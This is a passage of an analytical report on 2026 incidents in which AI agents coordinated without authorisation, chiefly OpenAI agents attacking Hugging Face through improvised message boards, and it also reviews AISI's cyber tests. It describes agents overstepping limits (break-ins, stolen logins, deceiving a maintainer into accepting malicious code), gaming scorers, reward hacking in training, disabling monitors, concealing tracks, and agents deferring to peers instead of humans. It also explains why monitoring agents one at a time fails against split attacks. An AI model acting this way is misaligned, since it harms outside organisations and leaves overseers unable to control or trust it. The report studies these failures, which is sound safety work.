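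Von Arx and her co-authors think this group was probably separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, agents on two quite different tasks at OpenAI improvised message boards within weeks of each other, which would make a freak accident in one test a less likely explanation. But the two cases may not be independent evidence about AI agents in general, because models from the same company may share much of their training.

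### Further traces on the web

The report set off a search for other sites. Fortune (2026) described about 30 edits on a chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages in which agents worked on a single statistics task. By 10 September, volunteers claimed to have found at least 14 more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small, many were unconfirmed, and most had not been traced to a particular company.

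OpenAI confirmed in an update of 25 September that some of its agents had used public wiki pages as makeshift message boards, which then needed cleaning up. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the company had notified more than 100 organisations by the next day. That figure also includes sites where an agent had got past an access control or used an exposed password, which an agent can do alone, so it is not a count of coordinated cases.

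Much of this activity involved government websites. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-hour study of public traces of agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. It links part of the activity to the German wiki, where on 21 June an agent asked others for exact Australian prescription statistics and for help retrieving them. So at least one agent with this kind of task sought help from other agents, but the rest could have acted alone.

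*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar probing in North America, including two crude and unsuccessful hacking attempts. The researchers found no case in which an agent reached information that was not already public. Their evidence comes from a Portuguese web archive and another public web service, which recorded requests to websites but not conversations between agents.

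Copies of one model working on similar research tasks would send similar requests without any contact with each other. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its models often turn to government sites as authoritative sources, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* in The Straits Times. That would explain why many agents chose the same targets without coordinating, but not why some tried to force their way in.

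### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found coordination on a smaller scale in its own laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tackled security challenges on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

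Most of the 19 actions were not joint. They came mainly from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. An observer might have seen several parties agreeing, although one agent was writing for all of them. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

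The coordination was real but limited. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent made its GitHub login public for this purpose. The law firm Steptoe notes that AISI's technical report calls the shared repository a "message board" and that most runs that used it were of Mythos 5.

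Agents therefore acted differently because of what other agents had left behind. But the help passed mainly from earlier agents to later ones, and AISI's summary mentions no coordinators or division of labour like those that developed before the Hugging Face attack.

The limits of the agents' authority were also less explicit than at OpenAI. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not told them to stay away from real people, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* also reports that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Deceiving a stranger into accepting malicious code was not part of any task AISI had set, but the agents' instructions did not forbid it.

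AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole cause.

It is also uncertain whether the agents understood what they were doing. One agent, in reasoning quoted by iTnews, concluded that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have thought the developers it dealt with were part of the exercise. AISI calls the evidence on this point mixed. An agent that thinks it is deceiving fictional characters may still be pursuing a goal with great persistence, but its conduct is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it believed to be real.

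AISI investigated its own test, which weakens the account. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, but the two were still discussing its scope when AISI published.

Anderson includes the case in a list of three multi-agent incidents for the Cooperative AI Foundation, alongside the Hugging Face attack and the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. He questions how much the messages mattered. In the OpenAI case, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, and he thinks similar reasoning applies to AISI's agents. If he is right, the notes reached agents that were already misbehaving, and could have given them a method or an excuse without being the reason they misbehaved.

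### Misconduct without known coordination

Many other reports concern agents that broke rules while acting alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents, including agents escaping test environments, inventing results and trying to cover their tracks. The Decoder's summary of the incidents describes none as joint action.

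METR also concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without humans knowing. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the risk report also warns of collusion. Both points concern what agents might do together. The 44 incidents show that rule-breaking happened at more than one company, but not that instances helped one another.

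Several disclosures from the summer also don't describe agents in contact with one another. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three cases in which its models had left a test environment and intruded on real companies. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a chronology by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator. Meta's case involved one model that a testing firm had mistakenly given internet access. OpenAI confirmed on 11 September that its agents had earlier attacked RubyGems, a software service, but said they had carried out only "benign tasks".

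Later disclosures do not add a case of coordination either. On 20 October, OpenAI described two agents that had disabled or weakened their monitoring during separate coding jobs, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

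In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) describes another case, in which Google DeepMind set up a swarm of agents to solve mathematical problems and the agents began "cheating and counter-cheating". DeepMind intended the agents to work together, and only the cheating was unexpected. A record of agents exchanging messages in such a system would not be evidence of unauthorised coordination.

### Moltbook

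A far larger gathering of agents began in January 2026, when Moltbook opened. It is a social network where agents post, comment and vote while people watch. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks. Many posts were about consciousness or wanting more autonomy, and some observers took them as a sign that agents were organising themselves.

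People were involved at every stage. Gizmodo pointed out that an agent could join only if its user signed it up, and called the idea of free-wheeling autonomy there "perhaps a bit overstated". Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database. The database showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per account. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program. The news site 404 Media found that the exposed database also let people post under any agent's name.

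Activity was also much lower than the registrations suggested. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted 47,241 agents over 23 days, about 3 per cent of the claimed total. These agents still produced 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments.

The account figures do not show what share of that text people wrote or prompted. A user might write a post, tell an agent what to write, give it a personality that makes certain topics likely, or leave it alone, and the resulting posts can look the same. Dube and colleagues analysed topics, emotion and vocabulary, which do not identify who started a conversation. Models playing a familiar role on a site that invited it would also be likely to produce posts about machine liberation.

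Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of collective agency, even though many of its agents exchanged messages. It is also not evidence of unauthorised coordination, because users had sent their agents there to talk.

### A campaign that people directed

In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, unlike on Moltbook, agents accomplished serious work together, but they were carrying out the hackers' plan. Because the hackers had split the work up, neither the model's refusal safeguards nor Anthropic's monitoring detected the attack as a whole. Anderson concludes that a group of agents can be dangerous even if each member behaves acceptably when judged alone. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitoring agents one at a time fails when an attack is split up in this way.

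The hacking campaign broke Anthropic's rules, but the sub-agents were doing what their users wanted. The public account of who planned it comes from Anthropic, whose model the hackers used.

### The cases compared

The grades below rate only the evidence that instances adjusted their actions to one another in ways nobody had authorised. A case gets a strong grade only if there are records of messages that changed what other instances did, and someone other than the developer has examined those records.

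| Case | Contact between instances | Who instructed them | What exceeded their authority | Who has checked | Evidence of unauthorised coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | More than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI, through separate exercises | Contact with other agents, break-ins | METR and Redwood Research, using OpenAI's data | Strong |
| German wiki | Thousands of posts, with requests and replies | OpenAI, through timed research tasks | Writing to the internet, sharing answers | Independent researchers, using public data | Strong on contact, weak on motive |
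| AISI's cyber tests | Notes, accounts and files that later agents used | AISI, through a security challenge | Deceiving real people, planting malicious code | AISI itself; it planned a review by METR | Moderate |
| Other public wikis | Messages on some sites, usually few | Often unknown | Using public pages as message boards | Volunteers; OpenAI confirmed the practice in general | Weak for most individual sites |
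| Government websites | One known request for help, on the German wiki | Probably OpenAI, through research tasks | Getting round access limits | Two outside groups, using public traces | Weak |
| METR's 44 incidents | None in the published summary | Staff at four AI companies | Escapes, invented results, concealment | METR | None |
| Moltbook | Extensive and open | Users | Nothing, as far as contact is concerned | Security researchers, journalists and academics | None |
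| GTG-1002 campaign | Division of work under human direction | Hackers | Nothing their users had not wanted | Anthropic | None |

### Base rates, unreported cases and cause

None of these reports shows how often agents coordinate without permission. Calculating a rate requires counting both the cases and the occasions on which one could have occurred. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 per cent of its runs, and Anthropic found three cases in 141,006, but both figures include misconduct of any kind, not only joint action. The two reviews also covered different tasks, permissions and models, so the difference between the figures is weak evidence of how the companies' agents compare.

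Comparing models can mislead even within AISI's tests, because the runs were not independent of one another. Some agents used accounts that others had left for them, so one unusual agent may have increased the number of affected runs after it. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but this difference may overstate how much more prone Mythos 5 is to misbehave.

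Public incident databases can't fill the gap. The OECD's monitor, which relies on AI-generated summaries of news reports, lists the German wiki incident three times. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates their start to May 2023. A third entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines them with the Hugging Face attack. Counting entries would therefore give three incidents in different years, but there was only one, which ran from May to July 2026.

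The test setting limits what any incident rate would mean. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, compared the summer's disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI and found that the incidents in all three arose in tests with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use. The firm also warned that treating them as one phenomenon would lead to the wrong remedies, because different controls had failed in each.

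Unreported cases are a separate problem, because most of what happens inside a company becomes public only if the company discloses it. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes OpenAI's first reports under a new disclosure framework. Those reports appeared two weeks after the outside researchers had published their findings on the wiki. According to a Reuters report that Willison quotes, OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

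Outside researchers can find only coordination that leaves a trace. DSEwiki kept a record of every edit longer than 64 characters, which allowed collusion.wiki to reconstruct pages that the administrator had deleted. Other sites had different rules, and some pages are permanently lost. Majid and colleagues also found that some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. Researchers are therefore more likely to discover clumsy coordination on a site with a good archive than careful coordination elsewhere. Reports also tend to leave out uneventful behaviour, such as an agent reading an invitation to cheat and ignoring it. Without a count of those agents, nobody can tell how persuasive the invitations were.

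Cause is the hardest thing to establish from a case report. AISI's tests combined a capable model, a hard challenge, open internet access and the lack of an explicit prohibition. The investigators could see that some agents misbehaved without the faulty prompt, but they had not designed the tests to separate the other factors. Isolating the effect of the messages would require running the same agents on the same tasks with the channel closed, and none of the published accounts includes such a comparison.

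## What the agents' recorded reasoning shows

The Hugging Face attack is the only case of joint action in which outside investigators have read the agents' chains of thought at length. These records are more direct evidence of motive than messages or outcomes, because they contain plans, doubts and calculations that the agents wrote down before acting. Readers of the same passages still disagree about whether the agents were trying to score well, helping one another, following orders or imitating human writing.

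### Reasons for joining the attack

GPT-5.6 Sol labelled a main motive for each of the 100 agents in METR's sample from the busiest hour, about 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. It also tagged every reason for joining that it found in an agent's reasoning, so one agent could have several tags.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To get the scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
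| To find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| To explore, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent had assigned the work, or agents were dividing it up | 25 |
| To reset the software the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

The tags add up to 367, or between three and four per agent. At least 86 agents must have had both of the most common tags, so the table does not show whether the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or to find solutions. Among the labels for main motive, understanding the scorer was more common than finding solutions, by about 60 to 30.

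The motives overlapped in one agent's reasoning. JAN183411, which became a leading coordinator that afternoon, hoped to find hidden logs of earlier attempts at its exact task. It knew another agent had searched one collection and found nothing, but thought even failed attempts might contain new ideas. It also noted that it had a large budget and could help the "broader ecosystem". According to METR, agents often had no clear explanation of how the attack would help them and acted in the broad hope of finding something worth sharing.

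A number of agents guessed that Hugging Face might host part of the scorer or the software they had to attack, and the investigators could not work out why. PHASEONE[big], the successor that had organised much of the earlier research, sent agents to look for such a link while noting that there probably wasn't one. They found nothing, and PHASEONE[big] then seems to have lost interest in the attack. If so, that counts against habit as an explanation, because a routine triggered by the message board would not depend on whether Hugging Face was useful. But PHASEONE[big]'s transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

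Only 21 agents gave helping others as a reason, which seems low given METR's general conclusion that a readiness to help peers drew agents into the attack. But the tags cover only what agents wrote, and agents often joined an existing project without much deliberation, so a disposition to help could have influenced them without appearing as a reason. The sample also covers only one morning hour. Agents that joined later, when coordinators were assigning more of the work, may have had different reasons.

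### Knowing that the attack was off limits

Agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond their instructions. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." On their first visit to OpenAI, the investigators scanned between 10 and 30 transcripts for such remarks. They found strong evidence that agents knew the behaviour was unintended, and they found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. The scan was too small to show what share of the 700 attackers knew this, but it suggests that the agents did not simply misunderstand the exercise.

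Knowing the limits rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. It may have taken its peers' conduct as a sign that the attack was acceptable, or it may have wanted to join them regardless.

METR describes one agent that declined to take part. It concluded that another agent was probably responsible for some malicious files on Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Other agents may have refused too. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack* reports that OpenAI wrote that some agents did not "partake in their misaligned behavior".

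Other agents took part but set themselves limits. One had a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's running servers. It decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but went on using logins it had no right to. A second agent found that it could send email from the compromised Modal workspace and considered politely asking a researcher for access to a restricted dataset. It doubted that this was appropriate and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the second agent obeyed.

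In its reasoning, the first agent identifies the agent that vetoed the email as 38148C. This appears to be the agent that had found the Hugging Face logins and shared them with the others. If so, the same agent was willing to share other people's credentials but would not allow an unwanted email. The agents could evidently apply ethical rules, but did so unevenly.

Almost none of the agents considered telling a human. A scan of all the transcripts found ten possible cases, of which between three and six were real, but no agent followed through or looked for a way to reach a person. One thought it was not its task to report exposed credentials. Another recognised a serious breach but saw no user it could notify. A few turned to the board instead, including one that found a private key in some logs and called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently.

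In their recorded reasoning, the agents rarely considered hiding their actions from people, though there were exceptions, such as when one agent gave malicious code a harmless-sounding description. They often planned ways round automated security checks, and when they discussed altering their transcripts, the cases METR saw were all attempts to fool the scorer.

### Experiments that put an agent's own task at risk

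Much of the group's research depended on agents volunteering for tests that could make them fail their own tasks while producing information for the others. METR calls these tests "self-risking experiments". For example, agents left signals behind to learn about the scorer, and a faulty signal could interrupt the scoring.

Agents also experimented on their targets, the software they had to attack. They had built easier versions of several targets and hoped the system would load one if the original went down. To test this, an agent had to take down its own target. If the replacement did not load, the agent could not restore the original and would almost certainly fail. The investigators had seen no successful replacement by 13 July.

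In one case, an agent would authorise the test only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath", a video game term for a death that cannot be undone. The volunteer believed it was poisoned and therefore already disqualified. It saw no way to fix this and decided to run the test.

The agent KAM1196A was less willing. It had promised to take down its target, reasoning that the coordinator expected a sacrifice and that "We should obey collective", but later tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that continuity and fairness were reasons to go ahead. It decided to keep the promise, but METR could not confirm that it did.

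EARLY[big] was an unusual recruit because it had a very large budget left, but it believed it was poisoned. It considered whether helping the team would forfeit its own chance, and other agents urged it to go ahead. It concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Agent 49903, which had first proposed the signals, made the opposite choice. Near the end of its run, it prepared a more ambitious test of a new way of cheating. It then estimated that the new method would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, while the risk of spoiling its own run might be above 20 per cent. Minutes before submitting its answer, it deleted the signal it had set up. The published part of its reasoning does not mention any benefit to other agents.

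Some volunteers probably lost their runs. On the evening of 9 July, an agent told others to stop a risky experiment because the agents trying it had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped in the previous five minutes, while no more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. METR did not have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

Agents also helped when there was less at stake. They shared discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and some built tools for tasks they did not have. Explicit trades were rare, although two agents once agreed to watch over each other's replacement files. The investigators did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. But agents preferred work that also helped with their own tasks, and a few worked mainly on those tasks.

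### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing its task. It can give up that chance and instead run an experiment that will raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The numbers are invented, but the choice resembles the one the recruiters described.

expected passes lost = 0.02

expected passes gained by others = 300 × 0.01 = 3

An agent that cares only about its own score refuses, because it would lose 0.02 expected passes and get nothing back. It would accept only if it expected a return, such as another agent running a similar experiment for its benefit.

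Suppose an agent that cares about its peers values another agent's pass *w* times as much as its own. It accepts the bargain if 3*w* is greater than 0.02, or *w* is greater than 1/150. An agent that cared 100 times more about its own pass than about anyone else's would still accept, so accepting is evidence of only slight concern for others.

An obedient assistant can decide without doing the calculation. It accepts if it treats the coordinator's message as an instruction, and refuses if it puts the operator's original rules first.

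Changing the numbers shows when these agents would act differently from one another. In the table below, the peer-helper values every agent's pass equally, and the obedient assistant treats the coordinator's request as an order.

| Own chance of passing | Expected passes gained by others | Score-seeker | Peer-helper | Obedient assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
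| 0%, because it is already disqualified | 3 | Has no reason to refuse | Accepts | Accepts |
| 50% | 3 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| 50% | 0.03 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

Like the disqualified agent, several of the best-documented volunteers had nothing to lose, or thought they had nothing to lose. Their behaviour is therefore a weak test of concern for others. Mild curiosity or a single request may be enough to persuade an agent in that position, and all three types may behave alike.

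A peer-helper is easiest to tell apart from an obedient assistant when the agent has a good chance of passing and the others would gain little. Agent 49903 was closest to this situation when it withdrew, because it still hoped to pass and thought the experiment had little value. A score-seeker would have refused, but a peer-helper might have too. The refusal does not fit an agent that sacrifices itself whenever the group has a use for it.

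One agent showed a clearer sign of helping. It still hoped to pass when it decided to leave a signal for the others, even though it noted that the information would be of no use to itself. This is closer to the case where an agent with a real chance of passing accepts a risk to its own task in order to help. But the published passage does not mention the risk, so the agent may have thought there was none.

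The agents were wrong about what they stood to gain or lose. The check they feared did not exist, so a poisoned agent that volunteered was risking a pass it was almost certain to get. Volunteering was a bad choice for everyone, but what it shows about an agent's motive depends on what the agent believed at the time.

### Goals, copies and shared rewards

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the records show agents pursuing goals. She explains why in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (Patel and Cotra, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In her account, the models learned concepts such as sacrifice and the collective from human text, and reinforcement learning then taught them to pursue goals creatively. She accepts that some of their behaviour, such as their eagerness to use message boards, may be closer to instinct. But she argues that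 no reward could have directly reinforced the whole plan, because the models had not attacked Hugging Face in training. The agents also considered several theories of how the scorer worked and made backup plans for fooling it, which she thinks a simple habit would not produce.

Cotra also offers an explanation for why agents would try to score well in a test that could not reinforce their behaviour. A model that made an effort only in training would be useless afterwards, so its developer would discard it and train another. The models that remain are those that keep trying in tests and in ordinary use.

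She describes the agents as willing to accept a loss if the others stood to gain a lot, but not if the gain was small. KAM1196A's hesitation and 49903's withdrawal fit this description, but they are only two cases. METR gives no count of the agents that refused to volunteer, so it is hard to say how the size of the benefit affected the agents' decisions.

Patel suggests that earlier training may have given agents a shared reward, so that one agent's success also counted for the others. In the worked example, the agent's own score would then include the three passes the group gained. A score-seeker would accept the bargain for the same reason as a peer-helper, so observers could not tell the two apart by watching who volunteered.

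Patel also stresses that the agents were largely copies of one model with similar prompts. If one copy decided to join, the others were likely to do the same, even if they had no concern for one another. The silence of about 1,200 agents may therefore be closer to a few decisions repeated many times than to 1,200 people separately deciding to say nothing. The agents' choices were not perfectly correlated, since at least one refused to join and another withdrew from its own experiment.

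### Weak boundaries, loyalty and imitation

Another proposal is that the agents did not clearly distinguish themselves from one another. On this view, the same intelligence can be applied to different tasks. Training changes the model rather than an individual agent, so it may never teach the model to defend one run's interests against another's. When an agent reads a note that seems useful for its task, it may treat the note almost as its own reasoning. This would explain why the agents cooperated so readily and did not think of reporting to a person outside the exchange.

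The records are hard to reconcile with a complete lack of boundaries. Agents chose names, tracked their own budgets and distinguished their own chances from the team's gain. Some worried about impersonation and signed their messages. A defender of the proposal could answer that a model can track names and budgets without caring which agent succeeds. It is harder to explain in this way why KAM1196A tried to keep its budget when another agent wanted it to act.

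An experiment could test the idea by giving new instances the same note and changing only its stated author, who might be another agent, an earlier run of the same agent or a stranger. If boundaries are weak, the stated author should make little difference to how the instances respond.

At most six agents in METR's transcripts considered alerting a person, so the great majority left no sign of having chosen between humans and other AIs. The evidence therefore does not support some commentators' claim that nearly all the agents explicitly chose loyalty to other AIs over humans. One agent thought about withholding a method from the board, apparently because other agents' use of it might alert people, who would then fix the flaw. We would not expect this from an agent that was unconditionally loyal to the group.

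It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some agents treated their peers as an authority. When they had doubts, they consulted the board and accepted its answer, as with the vetoed email, and did not look for a human authority. This could be as dangerous as loyalty in practice, but if the agents lacked a clear and familiar way to report problems, the remedy might be simpler.

The agents may also have been applying what they had learned from earlier training in collaboration. KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective fits this explanation, as does the fact that 25 agents' reasons for joining included an assignment or the division of work.

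The agents' dramatic language could be an imitation of human text. The models had learned from writing in which comrades make sacrifices and teammates keep their promises, so an agent in a similar situation might produce similar words. Before their last visit to OpenAI, the investigators could not tell how much of the talk about holds and vetoes was functional and how much was what Cotra calls "weird play-acting". When they traced projects from one agent to another, they found that much of it organised real work. This makes pure role-play unlikely, but the agents could have coordinated effectively in imitated language without having the feelings or loyalties it suggests.

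### Whether chains of thought reveal causes

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's action. An unfaithful one may leave out something that influenced the model, as Højmark and colleagues warned, or give a plausible justification for something the model would have done anyway.

One way to test faithfulness is to change the written reasoning and see whether the action changes. An experimenter could, for example, remove the sentence about saving hundreds of agents and let the model continue. If it still volunteered just as often, that sentence was probably not the cause. The investigators could not run this test on the deactivated research model.

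The records are still worth taking seriously. The agents worked on multi-step problems over hours or days and had to write down at least some of their plans to carry them out. The plans often matched what happened next. For example, when an agent wrote that it would fake the result of a command, investigators could see a mismatch between the command and its result soon afterwards.

The agents also wrote as though nobody would judge their thoughts. They put a lot of effort into altering the record of their actions, but a scan for attempts to manipulate their chains of thought found none. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the models had learned not to worry about a scorer reading them. They might also have picked up the idea from the benchmark's paper. Either way, the agents probably wrote less guardedly than they would have if they had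 expected their reasoning to be marked.

These arguments are stronger for plans and knowledge than for motives. If an agent writes that an action is outside its task and then takes the action, the record is good evidence that it had this information. The record is weaker evidence of why it acted. The agent that left a signal wrote in its reasoning that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." It did not explain why it should care about the shared pool. It might have valued the others' success, followed a habit of contributing or repeated a social convention it had learned.

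### A participant as the judge

Another weakness of the motive tags is that the model that assigned them had taken part in the attack. As METR feared, it may have judged the agents too charitably. It might also have recognised its own style of reasoning and filled in motives that were not stated in the text.

A bias towards charitable readings might have led the model to overstate how many agents wanted to help others, yet it found that reason in only 21 of the 100. The individual stories, which give more striking evidence of helping, are more exposed to this bias than the low count is, because the model selected them and often summarised them.

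Errors could also go the other way. When the model looked for agents interested in tampering with their transcripts, it found at least 20 per cent under a narrow interpretation and about 50 per cent under earlier, looser criteria. A similar change in the definition of helping could change that count by as much. The figures in the table are therefore more useful as a rough ranking of motives than as measurements.

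The investigators also have evidence that does not depend on the tags. They read many messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves, and the order of events also points to the scorer. A better check would be to have people, or a model from another company, label a random sample without seeing the existing tags.

### The dispute over human words

In biology, "altruism" can mean behaviour that helps another to the helper's own disadvantage, whatever the motive. The agents' experiments may meet that definition without being altruistic in the everyday sense of caring about the other's welfare. In the published passages where an agent seems to describe its own help as altruistic, the wording is METR's paraphrase, so the agent may not have used the word itself.

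Talk of death and sacrifice can also mislead. Patel compares the agents that set up signals to soldiers who test an escape route so that others can learn whether the enemy is watching it. The comparison explains the structure of the experiment, but a soldier who volunteers may lose decades of life. The agents would normally have stopped when they submitted their answers, so they risked only a passing score and the rest of their budgets. The transcripts don't establish that they experienced this as a loss.

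Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research who was not part of the investigation, told Gizmodo he was surprised by the altruism between agents. He said AI was becoming more like "a second intelligent species" than a tool that follows instructions. He also thought people were treating the attack too much as a demonstration of what AI can do and not enough as a failure to control it. His point about control does not depend on whether the agents resemble a species.

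Cotra agrees that the agents' drives are in many ways alien. She answers the charge of anthropomorphism by pointing out that they learned from human text and then learned to pursue goals, so some human concepts describe their behaviour well. She argues that avoiding words such as "goal" and "motive" would make it harder to predict what they will do. Her argument supports those words well, since the agents changed their methods as their beliefs about the scorer changed. It gives less support to words such as "loyalty" or "altruism", which suggest that the agents would also put one another first in quite different situations.

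Comparisons with people can also make AI agents seem safer than they are. Patel points out that developers could train a group of agents for its joint success, which might make them far more cooperative than people. Before the reports appeared, he had expected any conspiracy among AI agents to collapse as soon as one of them told a human. He now thinks this check works among people partly because they develop separately and so differ from one another, unlike copies of a model. No agent in the transcripts that METR examined told a human.

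## What the training and test records show

The agents' reasoning in July reveals little about why they were ready to cheat and to help one another. OpenAI looked for the answer in its training records. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack an outlier in which three conditions coincided: impossible tasks, models that kept working for very long periods, and messages that led other agents away from their own exercises. It traces the agents' response back to behaviour that had earned rewards in training.

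OpenAI reached this conclusion by searching the models' written reasoning, actions and final answers in millions of past training and evaluation runs. Knowing what had happened in July helped the company recognise similar behaviour. It also led the company to look for precursors, and people who look for precursors of a known outcome usually find some.

### Cheating and probing that earned rewards

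In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could feed inputs to a hidden copy of the library and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. It found a flaw that let it reach the hidden copy directly and submitted the original code as its answer. The agent received a reward, and training made the behaviour more likely.

Most of the cheating OpenAI found was more ordinary, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. OpenAI notes that a good agent should sometimes find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise. It says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has noticed. A patch ends the rewards for a particular trick, but the model may keep what it learned from earlier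 rewards.

The models also learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings, especially when a tool or an internet connection did not work. One agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site and set its update time to noon on 22 April 2025, but the site's interface had no way to do this. The agent explored widely, found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. This kind of behaviour also earned rewards. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to catch them all.

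Rewards can explain why such behaviour recurs, but not how it began. Training could reinforce a way round an obstacle only after an agent had found one, so each agent could already search for means to an end. The model may then have learned a narrow routine, such as looking for administrator rights whenever a tool fails, or a broad aim, such as completing the task by whatever method works. Copying a library and changing the time on a post have few steps in common, which is some evidence for the broad aim. But OpenAI picked these examples from a very large number of runs, and they may not come from a single disposition.

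OpenAI also measured how often agents probed their surroundings in ways that were out of bounds. In one of the runs that contributed to the research model, the rate rose over the part of training shown in OpenAI's chart. We would expect this if rewards had strengthened the behaviour. But the rate could also have risen because the model became better at finding weaknesses, because later training included more faulty tasks, or because the model began to describe its actions more openly and the search caught more of them. OpenAI's report doesn't compare tasks where probing had led to reward with tasks where it had not, which would help to separate these explanations.

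Parts of the July attack had precedents in May. On 13 May an agent in a training run guessed that a file it needed might be on Hugging Face, and used somebody else's exposed login token to look for it. This qualifies Cotra's argument that no reward could have directly reinforced the whole plan, because although the plan as a whole was new, an agent had already used a stranger's login during training. OpenAI does not say whether this agent earned a reward, or whether its run contributed to the model behind the attack.

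### From a collaboration tool to improvised notes

Communication between agents has a different origin. OpenAI had deliberately taught its models to cooperate through its official tool for sub-agents, and collaboration was one of the abilities it trained the research model to advance. OpenAI believes this training carried over to runs where the tool was unavailable and the agents had unrelated tasks.

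Exchanges between agents often began innocently, when one agent left a note in a shared system as a memory aid or to test how the system worked. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present and used the same place to ask for help. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, an agent writes its answer to question 12 of a test into a web address, along with a request for the answer to question 19. Real exchanges of this kind were rare in training, but they occurred with some of OpenAI's models, including the research model, and training then reinforced them. OpenAI thinks this probably made it more obvious to the agents in July that they could use the package store as a message board.

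Rewarding an agent for its own task would strengthen asking for help and reading the replies, because those steps lead to a pass. It is less clear why it would strengthen answering another agent's question, which benefits the helper only if it gets help in return. When agents work together through the official tool, a sub-agent's help contributes to the success of the whole job. If OpenAI rewards that joint success, training with the tool is the more likely source of the helping that METR saw in July. This is a conjecture, because OpenAI's report does not describe how it divides rewards between collaborating agents.

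In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent throughout, but more serious cases, such as agents passing each other data that OpenAI had not meant them to share, rose sharply. OpenAI plots the serious cases on an expanded scale, which suggests that they remained a small part of the total.

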